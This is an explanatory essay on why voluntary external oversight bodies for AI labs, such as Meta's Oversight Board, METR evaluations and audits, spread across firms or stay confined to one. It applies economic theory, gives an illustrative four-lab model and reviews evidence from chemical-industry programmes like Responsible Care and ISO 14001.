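# Why voluntary external oversight bodies for AI labs spread or stay confined to one firm

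## What counts as an external oversight body, and how to tell whether it has spread

An external oversight body is a group outside a company's management that reviews, judges or constrains what the company does. Governments impose many of these bodies, such as bank supervisors. Others are voluntary, meaning that a company agreed to them without any legal duty, sometimes in the hope of preventing a law. Much of the outside oversight of AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, is voluntary.

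Some voluntary oversight bodies reach many more firms than others. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has paid since 2020 for an independent Oversight Board that rules on disputed posts. No rival has publicly joined it, and by the spring of 2026 none had publicly shown interest, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Early in 2026, Meta also gave METR, a nonprofit that measures dangerous abilities in AI systems, access to its most capable internal models, as did Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the results.

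### The forms oversight takes

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define an ethics board broadly, as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. This includes employee committees such as AETHER, which advises Microsoft's leadership. But management can disband an employee committee at any time, and its members depend on the company for their jobs. Schuett and colleagues describe an external board as a separate legal entity, with a contract that sets out the board's and the company's obligations to each other.

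Meta's Oversight Board is external in this way, and it rules on disputes that people bring to it. A trust that appoints directors has less direct influence, because its trustees make no rulings themselves but choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main example among AI labs. Trustees with this power cannot stop an imminent model release, though they may change who decides about later ones.

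Outside evaluators and auditors examine and report, but they don't decide cases or pick directors. An evaluator typically tests a model or the safeguards around it, while an auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "auditing" for work that rests on deep, secure access to non-public information. In practice the two roles overlap. METR's 2026 exercise, for example, assessed whole companies as well as their models.

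A self-regulator is an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its member firms. American securities brokers have one called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning something similar for themselves in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA is an imperfect model for a voluntary scheme, because American law requires most brokers to join it.

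A committee of the company's own directors is not an external body, even when none of its members works in management, because directors govern the company and owe their legal duties to it. The two are easily confused because companies often promise both together. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed with the White House in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by the end of January. Only the auditor is an external body. A committee of directors also belongs to one company, so rivals can imitate it but cannot join it. A trust is in nearly the same position, since a rival that joined would have to give a competitor's trustees a say over its own board.

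### Joining, copying and resembling

An oversight body has spread when competing firms come under it too. It is confined when it keeps working but covers only the firm that founded it. It is hollowed out when it keeps its name but the company reduces its money, powers, access or members. A company can also dissolve the body, as Google did with its external AI advisory council one week after announcing it.

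These outcomes can follow one another, and the lines between them are not always clear. Nine of the eleven members of an AI ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned in 2022 after the company, without consulting the board, announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools. Axon then set up a new council that comments on a limited number of products. Schuett and colleagues treat the first board as effectively discontinued, which seems right, but someone who checked only whether Axon had an ethics board would have seen almost no change. A change in funding is often an earlier sign than a change in membership. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta cut its board's funding significantly in 2026. A smaller budget does not prove that a board has been hollowed out, but is a reason to check whether it still does the same work.

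Whether a body looks confined to one firm also depends on when one looks. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) coded fifty older control mechanisms, including the football referee and the automatic halt in stock trading, and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. If that is the usual start, a body that has only one member after a year or two has not failed. But the finding is little help in estimating the odds that a body will spread, because a list of mechanisms that later became familiar cannot show how many one-firm experiments died unnoticed.

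Spread is easy to overcount because firms can adopt similar practices without sharing an overseer. If the six companies that made the December pledges each hire a different auditor, auditing will have spread, but no auditor will cover more than one of them. That may still be very valuable, but auditors with one large client each are in a weaker position than a single auditor with six, and their findings will be hard to compare.

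Similar written policies are even weaker evidence that external oversight has spread, because a lab can adopt one without including outside review. METR's *Careers* page says most major AI developers have now adopted frontier safety policies, which state how a developer will handle dangerous capabilities. METR helped propose these policies, so it has some stake in the claim, but other reviewers see the same convergence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published and updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored such documents, credits Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 with firm commitments to outside compliance reviews but finds that such commitments are often discretionary.

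A company does not join an oversight body just because the body studies its products. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board published a study in July 2026 of whether leading AI models restrict free expression. The developers of those models did not accept any obligation to the board by being studied.

Even when a count of members is accurate, the terms each lab agreed to also need checking. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. An evaluator with five client labs may therefore have different powers at each, and the fifth lab may have joined because its contract was the weakest.

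### Credibility is a separate question

A body's credibility is separate from the number of firms it covers. Credibility here means how much reason informed outsiders have to think the body can and will act against the firm's wishes. Its ability to do so depends on its powers and what it can find out, and its willingness depends on what happens to its members and its income when they displease the firm.

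The definition requires reasons because popularity is a poor guide. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. An evaluator could be entirely independent of the labs and still fail to persuade people who distrust its associates.

Giving an oversight body more power can make it more credible but less widely adopted. Suppose five labs compete, and one of them, Alder, founds a review panel that publishes opinions on new models, which the labs may ignore. Joining takes some staff time, and three of the four rivals join. Outsiders learn little from this, because a lab that meant to ignore the panel would have joined too. Now suppose a panel with the same members can also hold back any release for sixty days. A lab that expects to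 be two months ahead of the market could lose its whole lead, and only one rival joins. But customers have much better reason to trust the two member labs, since a lab planning to rush out something risky would probably have stayed away.

Schuett and colleagues expect real companies to behave much like Alder's rivals. They point out that an external board could contract with several firms and would gain expertise and economies of scale by doing so, but they think few companies will make so strong a commitment because the board would be independent. They made this forecast in 2023 from argument, without data on refusals. It also may not hold for every feature of an oversight body. For instance, a secure way of handling trade secrets might let auditors see more and make companies less afraid to let them in.

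### The design features

Critics usually raise funding first, but whether the payer can stop, and how soon, matters at least as much as who pays. If a company pays an auditor for each job, the auditor's next fee depends on the firm it has just judged. A company may instead endow a trust. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, describes the trust behind Meta's board as irrevocable, which protects the money already in it but doesn't guarantee the next instalment. Donors pay for METR, although companies have given it model access and free usage. A founding member of Meta's board, writing in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, would like an industry-wide fund so that no single company controls the money. Firms would first have to agree to pay into it, so the problem of adoption would remain.

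Binding scope is the set of decisions on which the company must obey the body rather than just hear its advice. People often confuse how many decisions it covers with how strongly those decisions bind. Meta's board has a narrow scope because its rulings on individual posts bind the company but its policy recommendations do not. How strongly even the rulings bind is disputed. Schuett and colleagues hold that a contract can make an external board's decisions legally enforceable, but add that the worst legal consequence of disobeying is liability for breach. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law-review article, goes further and argues that the rulings technically bind no one. Much of the force of a "binding" decision therefore comes from the public consequences of defying it, such as resignations, staff protest or bad press. For most labs the question barely arises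 because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, an outsider today "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". They also argue that nobody should treat a power to stop something as real until someone has used or tested it, which is a demanding but sensible standard for judging credibility.

The appointment rule determines who chooses, renews and removes the members. The company, or a committee it sets up, usually picks the first ones. The board itself can choose later members, which Schuett and colleagues consider more independent, because a company that fills each vacancy can steer the board over time. They would also allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never for the substance of a decision. Renewal can weaken independence too, because a member who hopes for another three-year term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Auditors are hired, and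 Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, as well as waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms.

Access to information, publication rights and funding get less attention than other features but can matter just as much. Access limits what an oversight body can find out. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, and at the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Publication rights determine whether anyone else learns of a problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for full editorial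 control, with only temporary redactions for listed reasons such as security and privacy. It also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report. The letter is good evidence of what experts would find credible, but it does not show that labs will accept the conditions.

Exit terms can weaken a body's other rules if they let members leave unannounced. METR let companies leave its 2026 pilot without public notice, which made joining less risky but made the final list of participants harder to interpret. The power to change the founding documents directly affects whether a body can spread. Meta's Oversight Board cannot take on an AI lab until Meta approves amendments to the board's governing documents, so a body may stay confined to one firm because its founder will not share it, even if rivals want to join.

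### What the evidence can and cannot settle

Comparing Meta's board with METR does not show which feature matters, because the two differ in almost every respect. Meta's board gets its money from the company it judges and issues binding rulings on social media posts. METR relies on donations, studies the dangers of AI models and has no power to bind anyone. So few of these bodies exist that no third one differs from either in only one respect.

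Failed proposals are also hard to see, and a count of existing bodies leaves them out. Engadget reported that AI companies had held private talks with Meta's board, and a co-chair declined to name the companies. If those talks fail, no public list of refusals will include them, and outsiders won't know whether the obstacle was money, powers or fear of a competitor.

Firms also choose their own overseers, which makes the effect of oversight hard to judge. A cautious lab may pick a strict evaluator and behave well for unrelated reasons, so its good conduct is weak evidence that the oversight worked. A lab with something to hide may pick a weak evaluator. Many of the people who write about these bodies, such as board members and evaluators, also have an interest in promoting them. They often know the details best, so their factual accounts deserve more weight than their predictions about who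 will join.

Researchers can use formal models to work out when a firm would benefit from joining, and statistical studies of older industries to find out which firms joined voluntary programmes and whether their conduct improved. They can run experiments that change one feature at a time, such as who pays the overseer, and use case histories to establish the order of events and the pressures that made firms join, refuse or leave.

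## Theory: when a firm gains by joining a body that binds it

A firm that submits to an oversight body with real powers gives up choices it may later want back. Economists and political scientists offer three reasons a firm might do this anyway. It may want people to believe its promises, want a share in a good reputation, or hope to avoid new legislation. They also warn that a scheme that can't punish its members may appeal most to the firms that behave worst. None of the original work is about AI, so applying it to AI labs takes some care.

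### Making a promise believable

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has little reason to believe him if he just says so. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller now has good reason to believe him, and the buyer has gained by making one of his own options worse. The bet is a credible commitment, a promise that people believe because the person who made it would lose by breaking it or cannot break it.

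Schelling's buyer accepts a constraint to win a bargain, while a lab would usually accept one to earn the trust of customers, staff or governments, but the mechanism is the same. A lab may sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model, but everyone can see that release will be tempting once the model is finished and a rival is close behind. If an outside body can penalise or block the release, the promise no longer depends only on the lab's willingness to keep it.

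Schelling also noticed that the seller in his example can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. With an oversight body, the request for release is more likely to come from the lab itself, perhaps when the next instalment of funding is due. Bets with many people are harder to undo than a bet with one. Schelling also imagined businesses that take on such contracts and succeed only if they never renegotiate, so nobody can get them to make an exception. An overseer can therefore become more credible as more labs join, because one with six client labs has more to lose by doing one of them a favour. But its reputation suffers only if people hear about the favour, so the argument is much weaker for a body that keeps its findings confidential.

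North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, apply similar reasoning to the English Crown, a borrower that lenders could not easily force to pay. A ruler can make promises believable by building a record of keeping them or by accepting rules that leave no room to break them. They argue that a good record seldom suffices, because a ruler fighting for survival cares little about being able to borrow later. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 for one year, then refused to repay the principal, and his lenders waited until 1628 for it. An AI lab with years of good conduct could likewise be tempted to break its promises in a cash crisis or a close race, when they would matter most.

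After the revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary, Parliament bound the Crown in ways that resemble the design of an oversight body. Earlier kings had paid the judges and dismissed two chief justices for ruling against the Crown. After the revolution, judges kept their posts unless a court convicted them of a crime or both houses of Parliament removed them. Parliament controlled new taxes, audited spending and set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. The Crown also needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

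Government borrowing soared while interest rates fell, which is good evidence that lenders had come to trust the state. We can't tell which constraint earned that trust, because they were all introduced together. The government was still paying 14% interest in 1693, five years after the revolution, so lenders may have waited to see the constraints work.

The biggest difference is that Parliament had just removed one king and could threaten to remove another, while a voluntary oversight body has no such power over a lab. North and Weingast also argue that such an arrangement must be self-enforcing, meaning that each side still has reason to keep to it after signing, and this applies better to labs. King William got tax revenue for a war against France, and a lab that accepts an overseer must also keep getting something in return.

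### Sharing a reputation with competitors

A firm that joins such a body might gain a better reputation. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) treats voluntary environmental programmes as clubs, with the programme's reputation as the club good. A club good is something that many people can use without using it up but that the provider can keep outsiders from using, like a toll bridge. Customers and regulators would like to reward cleaner firms but can't tell which ones they are, and a firm's own claims don't help much. A programme's label is more believable because its rules are usually harder to change than one company's policy.

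Potoski and Prakash's later review, *Green Clubs* (2013), compares a label to a language, which is more useful the more people speak it. Each new member makes the label better known, but the benefit eventually tails off, because people can't use a label that every firm carries to tell which firms are better. Strict rules make the label more valuable but also harder to earn, so Potoski and Prakash expect stricter clubs to be smaller, as with Alder's panel. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash consider this conflict between attracting members and upholding standards inherent in all clubs.

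A formal model by van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, complicates this. Let θ be the strictness of the standard, α the cost to a firm of each extra unit of strictness, and c(n) each firm's share of the running costs when the club has n members. Consumers will pay a premium of up to f(θ) for a certified product. Firms keep joining as long as the premium covers their costs, so a club open to everyone grows until

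f(θ) − αθ − c(n) = 0.

As the standard θ gets stricter, the premium f(θ) rises quickly at first and then flattens out, while the cost of compliance αθ rises steadily. The surplus f(θ) − αθ and the membership are therefore largest at a moderate standard. A very lax club stays small because its label is worth almost nothing, so the founder of a very lax oversight body might attract more members by making it stricter, up to a point.

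In the model, an environmental group that wants the greatest total benefit would choose a fairly strict standard and a large club. An industry founder that can limit membership would choose a weaker standard and a smaller club, because it cares about members' average profit. If the law forces it to admit everyone, new members eliminate the profit and it has no reason to start a club. Van 't Veld and Kotchen assume that all firms are identical and, at first, that the club can check compliance perfectly. Neither is true of AI labs, but the result suggests why a founder might refuse to share its overseer.

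### Keeping a law away

Firms may also restrain themselves because they expect government to regulate them if they don't. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett 2000) models this by assuming that consumers can get a law only by organising politically, which is expensive. Firms can discourage them from organising by voluntarily providing part of what the law would require. To take invented numbers, suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and a campaign would cost them 4. They would gain 6 by campaigning, so voluntary restraint worth slightly more than 6 would leave them no reason to campaign. If campaigning gets cheaper, firms have to offer more.

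Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew. They measured that threat by membership in conservation groups. This supports the model, but not decisively, since members of these groups may also pressure companies directly.

The threat of a law is not always enough to make firms join an oversight body, because if voluntary restraint prevents the law, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that did nothing. Staying outside therefore has to put a firm at a disadvantage. Potoski and Prakash describe trade associations that require their members to join the programme, so a firm that refuses also loses the association's lobbying. Regulators can also treat participants more gently. Potoski and Prakash cite research on 33/50, a programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participating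 firms and rose by 8% for the rest. A large, well-known company may act even if others free-ride, because it suffers most when the whole industry's reputation is damaged.

A voluntary scheme doesn't prove that a law was coming. Lyon (2000) uses a more general model in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* to show that governments may offer firms publicity and technical help because political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. Potoski and Prakash argue that a wish to prevent laws can't explain why campaign groups that are often hostile to industry set up their own programmes. They seem right that the threat of a law isn't the full explanation, but such threats may still lead firms to join.

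### Why the worst firms may be keenest to join

So far, joining has meant accepting real burdens. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, consider what happens when it doesn't. If a scheme can't keep out or punish bad performers, and outsiders can't see how each firm behaves, the bad performers may benefit most from membership. They are more likely to face lawsuits, protests and inspections, and after an accident they can say they were following accepted practice. Membership takes little effort because they can adopt the rules on paper without changing what they do.

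This is adverse selection, which King and Lenox compare to the "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay a good car's price, so the owners of good cars don't sell. Similarly, if people suspect that members are no better than other firms, the label is worth less and good firms have less reason to earn it. Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which firms that joined in good faith relax once the label protects them.

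Other scholars think formal penalties matter less. Executives may shame a laggard at a closed meeting, firms may pick up new norms from each other, and the worst performers have the most to learn. King and Lenox tested both views in the American chemical industry and found that dirtier firms were indeed more likely to join.

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business summary of this research, notes that effective programmes often rely on the threat of regulation to discipline members and on third parties to check on them. The checks may matter more when the threat is strong, because the firms with most to fear from a law could well be the worst performers. Without inspections, the threat might fill a scheme with those firms.

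### An example with four labs

These arguments fit into a simple rule. The rule and its numbers are an illustration invented for this purpose, and none of the works above proposes them. A lab joins an oversight body if

reputation gain + gain from other members + avoided cost of staying outside > compliance cost + extra cost of joining a rival's body.

The last term is adapted from work on technical standards. *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* assumes that a firm gains more from joining a larger alliance but less if its rivals, especially close ones, are members. The paper applies this to nine computer companies that chose in 1988 between two alliances backing competing versions of the Unix operating system. A firm could likewise gain less from joining an oversight body founded by a rival if it fears that its secrets will reach the founder or that the founder will influence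 the rulings.

Suppose four labs, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, have compliance costs of 2, 5, 6 and 9. Membership gives each lab a reputation gain of 3, plus 1 for every lab that has already joined. Ash founds the body, so it avoids the cost of joining a rival's. The others then decide in the order listed. Each cell below gives a lab's total gain, then its total cost, when it decides.

| Situation | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Labs that join |
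|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict body, no threat | 3 and 2 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 6 | 4 and 9 | Ash |
| Regulatory threat worth 2 | 5 and 2 | 6 and 5 | 7 and 6 | 8 and 9 | Ash, Birch, Cedar |
| Same threat, rival cost of 2 | 5 and 2 | 6 and 7 | 6 and 8 | 6 and 11 | Ash |
| Weaker body, no threat or rival cost | 2 and 1 | 3 and 2.5 | 4 and 3 | 5 and 4.5 | All four |

Without a threat, only Ash joins. The body may work well, but the other labs would lose more than they gain by joining. The fact that only one lab has joined is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the body is badly designed.

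If the threat is worth 2, Birch and Cedar both join. Cedar joins only because Birch already has. If Ash were the only member, Cedar's gain of 6 would only equal its cost. Both labs would join if the threat were worth more than 1, and neither would if it were worth less. A small political change can therefore make several labs join at once, which can look like a sudden change of heart across the industry. One lab that refuses to join can also keep others out.

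If a firm loses 2 by joining a rival's body, that loss exactly offsets the threat, and Ash is again the only member. Giving up enough control to remove the loss would be as effective at attracting other firms as doubling the threat to 4. Unlike the threat, control over the body is something Ash can change.

The weaker body halves every compliance cost and lowers the reputation gain to 2. All four labs join without any threat. This is the best outcome by number of members, but the rules now require half as much of Dogwood, the lab that the strict body would have changed most. The result also depends on outsiders thinking reasonably well of the weaker body. If its reputation gain were below 1.5 from the start, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood would all stay out.

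The outcome is different if the reputation gain drops to 1.4 after all four labs have joined. Only Dogwood leaves, because the others still benefit from each other's membership. A body can therefore keep most of its members for some time after it has lost much of its credibility.

### What the example leaves out

Unlike the labs in the example, real labs don't know their costs. If Birch's cost is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the average is still 5, but Birch may reasonably wait to see what happens to Ash. An easy way out would reassure Birch, but it would also weaken the commitment, because a lab could leave whenever staying became painful.

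The example also assumes that the rules never change. Potoski and Prakash describe two opposite fears about rule changes. Outsiders worry that a sponsor will build a reputation for strictness and then quietly relax the rules. Firms worry that the sponsor will tighten the rules once they have spent money on complying and can't leave without embarrassment. When the threat is worth 2, Cedar comes out ahead by only 1 after joining, so it would regret joining if a new rule cost it 2, and it stays out if it expects such a rule.

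Voting rules can ease both fears. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes technical and management standards, requires approval from two thirds of the members who helped develop a standard and three quarters of all voting members. Potoski and Prakash also suggest giving outside stakeholders a say in the rules, or having another organisation certify the programme itself. None of these measures helps if the threat fades, because Cedar would then leave the strict body and Birch would follow.

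Ash may not want anyone else to join. The rule assumes that each new member makes the body more valuable, but part of Ash's gain may come from being the only lab with an overseer. If being the only one is worth 2 to Ash, and Birch's joining would end that while adding only 1, Ash does better by keeping Birch out. The example also does not fully show adverse selection, because membership improves every lab's reputation equally. If membership helped Dogwood far more than the others, Dogwood might be the first to apply to the weaker body.

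### What follows for funding, scope and appointments

Under the commitment argument, a lab should fund the body with money it can't take back, as when Parliament set taxes aside for the interest on loans. Under club theory, members should split the bill, as they would through an industry-wide fund, though the body then has a reason to keep them all happy. If firms pay only to prevent a law, their funding should shrink when the law becomes less likely. Adverse selection suggests that what the money buys matters more than where it comes from. A flat fee won't deter a bad performer that expects a large benefit from the label, but inspections might. The main conflict is over whether the funding should be permanent, because a lab that fears stricter rules later will want to be able to stop paying.

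The arguments differ most on how many of a firm's decisions the body should bind. For a commitment to be credible, the body must cover the decisions where the firm is most tempted to break it, and the firm must have no way around the body. In 1624 Parliament banned the Crown from selling monopolies over existing trades, but the Crown evaded the ban for as long as it could manage without Parliament's money. Similarly, a body that can block a model's public release achieves little if the lab can sell the same model privately. Club theory favors a moderate scope, while firms trying to prevent a law will offer only enough to satisfy the people who might pass it. The adverse selection argument favors a few duties that someone checks and enforces over a long list that no one does.

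There is more agreement about appointments, at least about the founder's role in them. If Ash can replace the members at will, outsiders have less reason to trust the body and Birch has less reason to join, so giving up that power should help with both. It is harder to say who should have the power instead. Letting member firms choose would ease their fear of stricter rules, but a club full of poor performers would probably choose lenient overseers. Campaigners or independent experts would be more credible to outsiders, but for that reason Cedar, with its narrow margin, might not join.

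## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

The American chemical industry is a good place to test whether weak schemes attract bad performers. Its main trade association has run the voluntary programme Responsible Care since 1989, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires factories to report their toxic emissions every year. Researchers can use these reports, rather than the programme's own figures, to compare members with non-members.

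### Who joined Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Nash has studied such codes in several industries and finds that trade associations impose them only where citizens and government distrust the industry or think it unsafe.

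The programme asked for little that an outsider could check. King and Lenox describe codes that listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A firm that used less paper in its offices could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, of which 130 were members in 1990. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size that made similar products. Firms were more likely to be members if they were dirtier than their peers or in dirtier lines of business. Large firms, well-known firms and firms that made little besides chemicals also joined more often.

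Adverse selection occurred but was fairly mild. The correlations King and Lenox report imply that the average member was about 0.3 standard deviations dirtier than the average non-member, after allowing for size and product. Members and non-members differed in size by more than one standard deviation. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

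Many of these firms had joined the association before Responsible Care existed, for its lobbying and other services, so their membership in 1990 is weak evidence that the programme attracted them. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test because they knew about the programme when they joined. They too were dirtier than firms that stayed out, though the estimated effect was only about half as large. King and Lenox did not find large numbers of dirty firms joining or clean firms leaving, so the collapse that the "market for lemons" theory predicts had not happened in the programme's first seven years.

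Responsible Care had not spread much either. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger counted 126 firms in the association in 1988 and 142 in 2001 in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. The programme covered most of the industry's output because the biggest companies already belonged to the association, but few of the others joined.

### Whether members became cleaner

Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, so almost any programme would have looked successful without a comparison group. Measured against similar plants, members improved each year by about a ninth of a standard deviation less than non-members. After 1990 non-members sped up their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention to the firms outside it.

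These comparisons can mislead because firms choose whether to join, and the ones that find pollution hardest to cut may be the most eager to join. King and Lenox tried to control for lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time. Members still appeared to improve more slowly relative to similar plants, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This method depends on the small number of firms that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss a real effect.

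Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables, which here means factors that push a company to join Responsible Care but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. Suppose Dow Chemical comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join, and joining also enrols its plant in Louisiana, which faced no such pressure. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such push, membership is the likely cause. The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant. Statistical checks gave no sign of this, though they can't rule it out.

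The data covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, plants whose owners were members emitted about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee. With the instruments, the estimated effect of membership shrank to between 3% and 5% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from the kind of firm that joined, and much less from firms slacking after joining.

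A later estimate, from a larger sample of 3,278 plants over the same years, was worse and put the increase in toxicity-weighted pollution due to membership at 15.9%. The estimate changed so much between versions that it is a poor guide to how much harm the programme did, if any. But none of these analyses, which used quite different methods, found that joining made the average member cleaner.

Accidents may be an exception. Economists studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same period and, using instrumental variables to correct for the choice to join, estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was 0.66 per 100 plants. Firms may follow advice on accidents more readily than advice on emissions because an explosion wrecks their own property and halts production, whereas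 routine emissions mostly hurt other people.

### What outside auditors added

The obvious remedy for critics to propose was outside auditing. The association was already moving towards it when Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported its response to Lenox's findings. It had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. It also pointed out that a world summit in Johannesburg had just recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. King and Lenox had published their results two years earlier, so poor results evidently didn't stop the programme from winning official praise.

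In an article for the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in improving the programme. From 2005, members had to hire accredited firms to audit their headquarters and a sample of their facilities, with the first round due by the end of 2007. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety performance, not whether its emissions had fallen below a set level.

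Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether third-party audits reduced emissions. Using data on 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010, they compared the change in programme members' emissions after certification began with the change at other plants. This comparison should remove any trend common to both groups, such as the effect of a new law. They also used instrumental variables to account for the choice to join. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

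*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach to study accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant effect. The study measured what the audits added to a programme that may already have been preventing some accidents, so its result is consistent with the earlier evidence that membership prevented accidents.

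In an earlier draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found some signs that members' emissions fell faster in 2009 and 2010. This may be because audits take several years to work, or because the recession affected member and non-member plants differently. The average effect in the final study deserves the most weight.

The 2013 draft also explains why the audits may have had little left to change. In 1988 government rules covered 13% of the activities that Responsible Care required, but by 2002 they covered 75%. An auditor who confirms that a company does what the law already demands will rarely change its behaviour, so an audit introduced in 1989 might have achieved more.

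The draft's design could not detect whether audits drove out some of the worst performers. To keep the comparison consistent, Vidovic and colleagues dropped plants that moved in or out of the programme, so any plants that left because of the audits would not appear in the results. Their departure could have made the label a better guide to which plants were clean, even if the remaining members behaved exactly as before. For judging credibility, this matters as much as whether audits change members' conduct.

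The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities still undergo the audits and that hazardous air pollutants have been cut by 6% since 2017. These figures cover only members, so they have the same weakness as the figures showing that the industry halved its emissions in the 1990s.

### Why ISO 14001 has a better record

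Audits look more useful in research on ISO 14001, the International Organization for Standardization's environmental management standard. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, draw up a plan and name the people responsible for it. Setting this up and paying an outside auditor costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on emissions.

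Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, 151 of which had certification by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which each facility was breaking the rules. Because facilities chose whether to join, they first estimated how likely each one was to seek certification, given its size, emissions, inspections and past compliance. They then adjusted the comparison for whatever else seemed to make facilities join.

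Certification reduced the time facilities spent out of compliance by about 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months over the two years. This is a large effect, since the average facility was out of compliance for less than three months. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about a week to more than three months.

Facilities with higher emissions were more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification, and more polluting firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. A scheme can evidently attract heavy polluters and still improve their conduct, so adverse selection is less worrying as long as membership requires real work.

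Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits explain why ISO 14001 worked and Responsible Care didn't. In 2005, when their study came out, Responsible Care was adopting audits modelled on those of ISO 14001. The later studies found no improvement from these audits, so audits can't be the whole explanation.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Potoski and Prakash looked at compliance with the law, which a factory can improve by keeping better records and fixing faulty equipment sooner. The studies of Responsible Care looked at emissions, and a factory can obey every rule without emitting any less. Studies of ISO 14001 and emissions also disagree with each other. Prakash and Potoski's *The Voluntary Environmentalists* concludes that members pollute less on average, but one study reviewed by Vidovic and colleagues found no link between certification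 and lower emissions.

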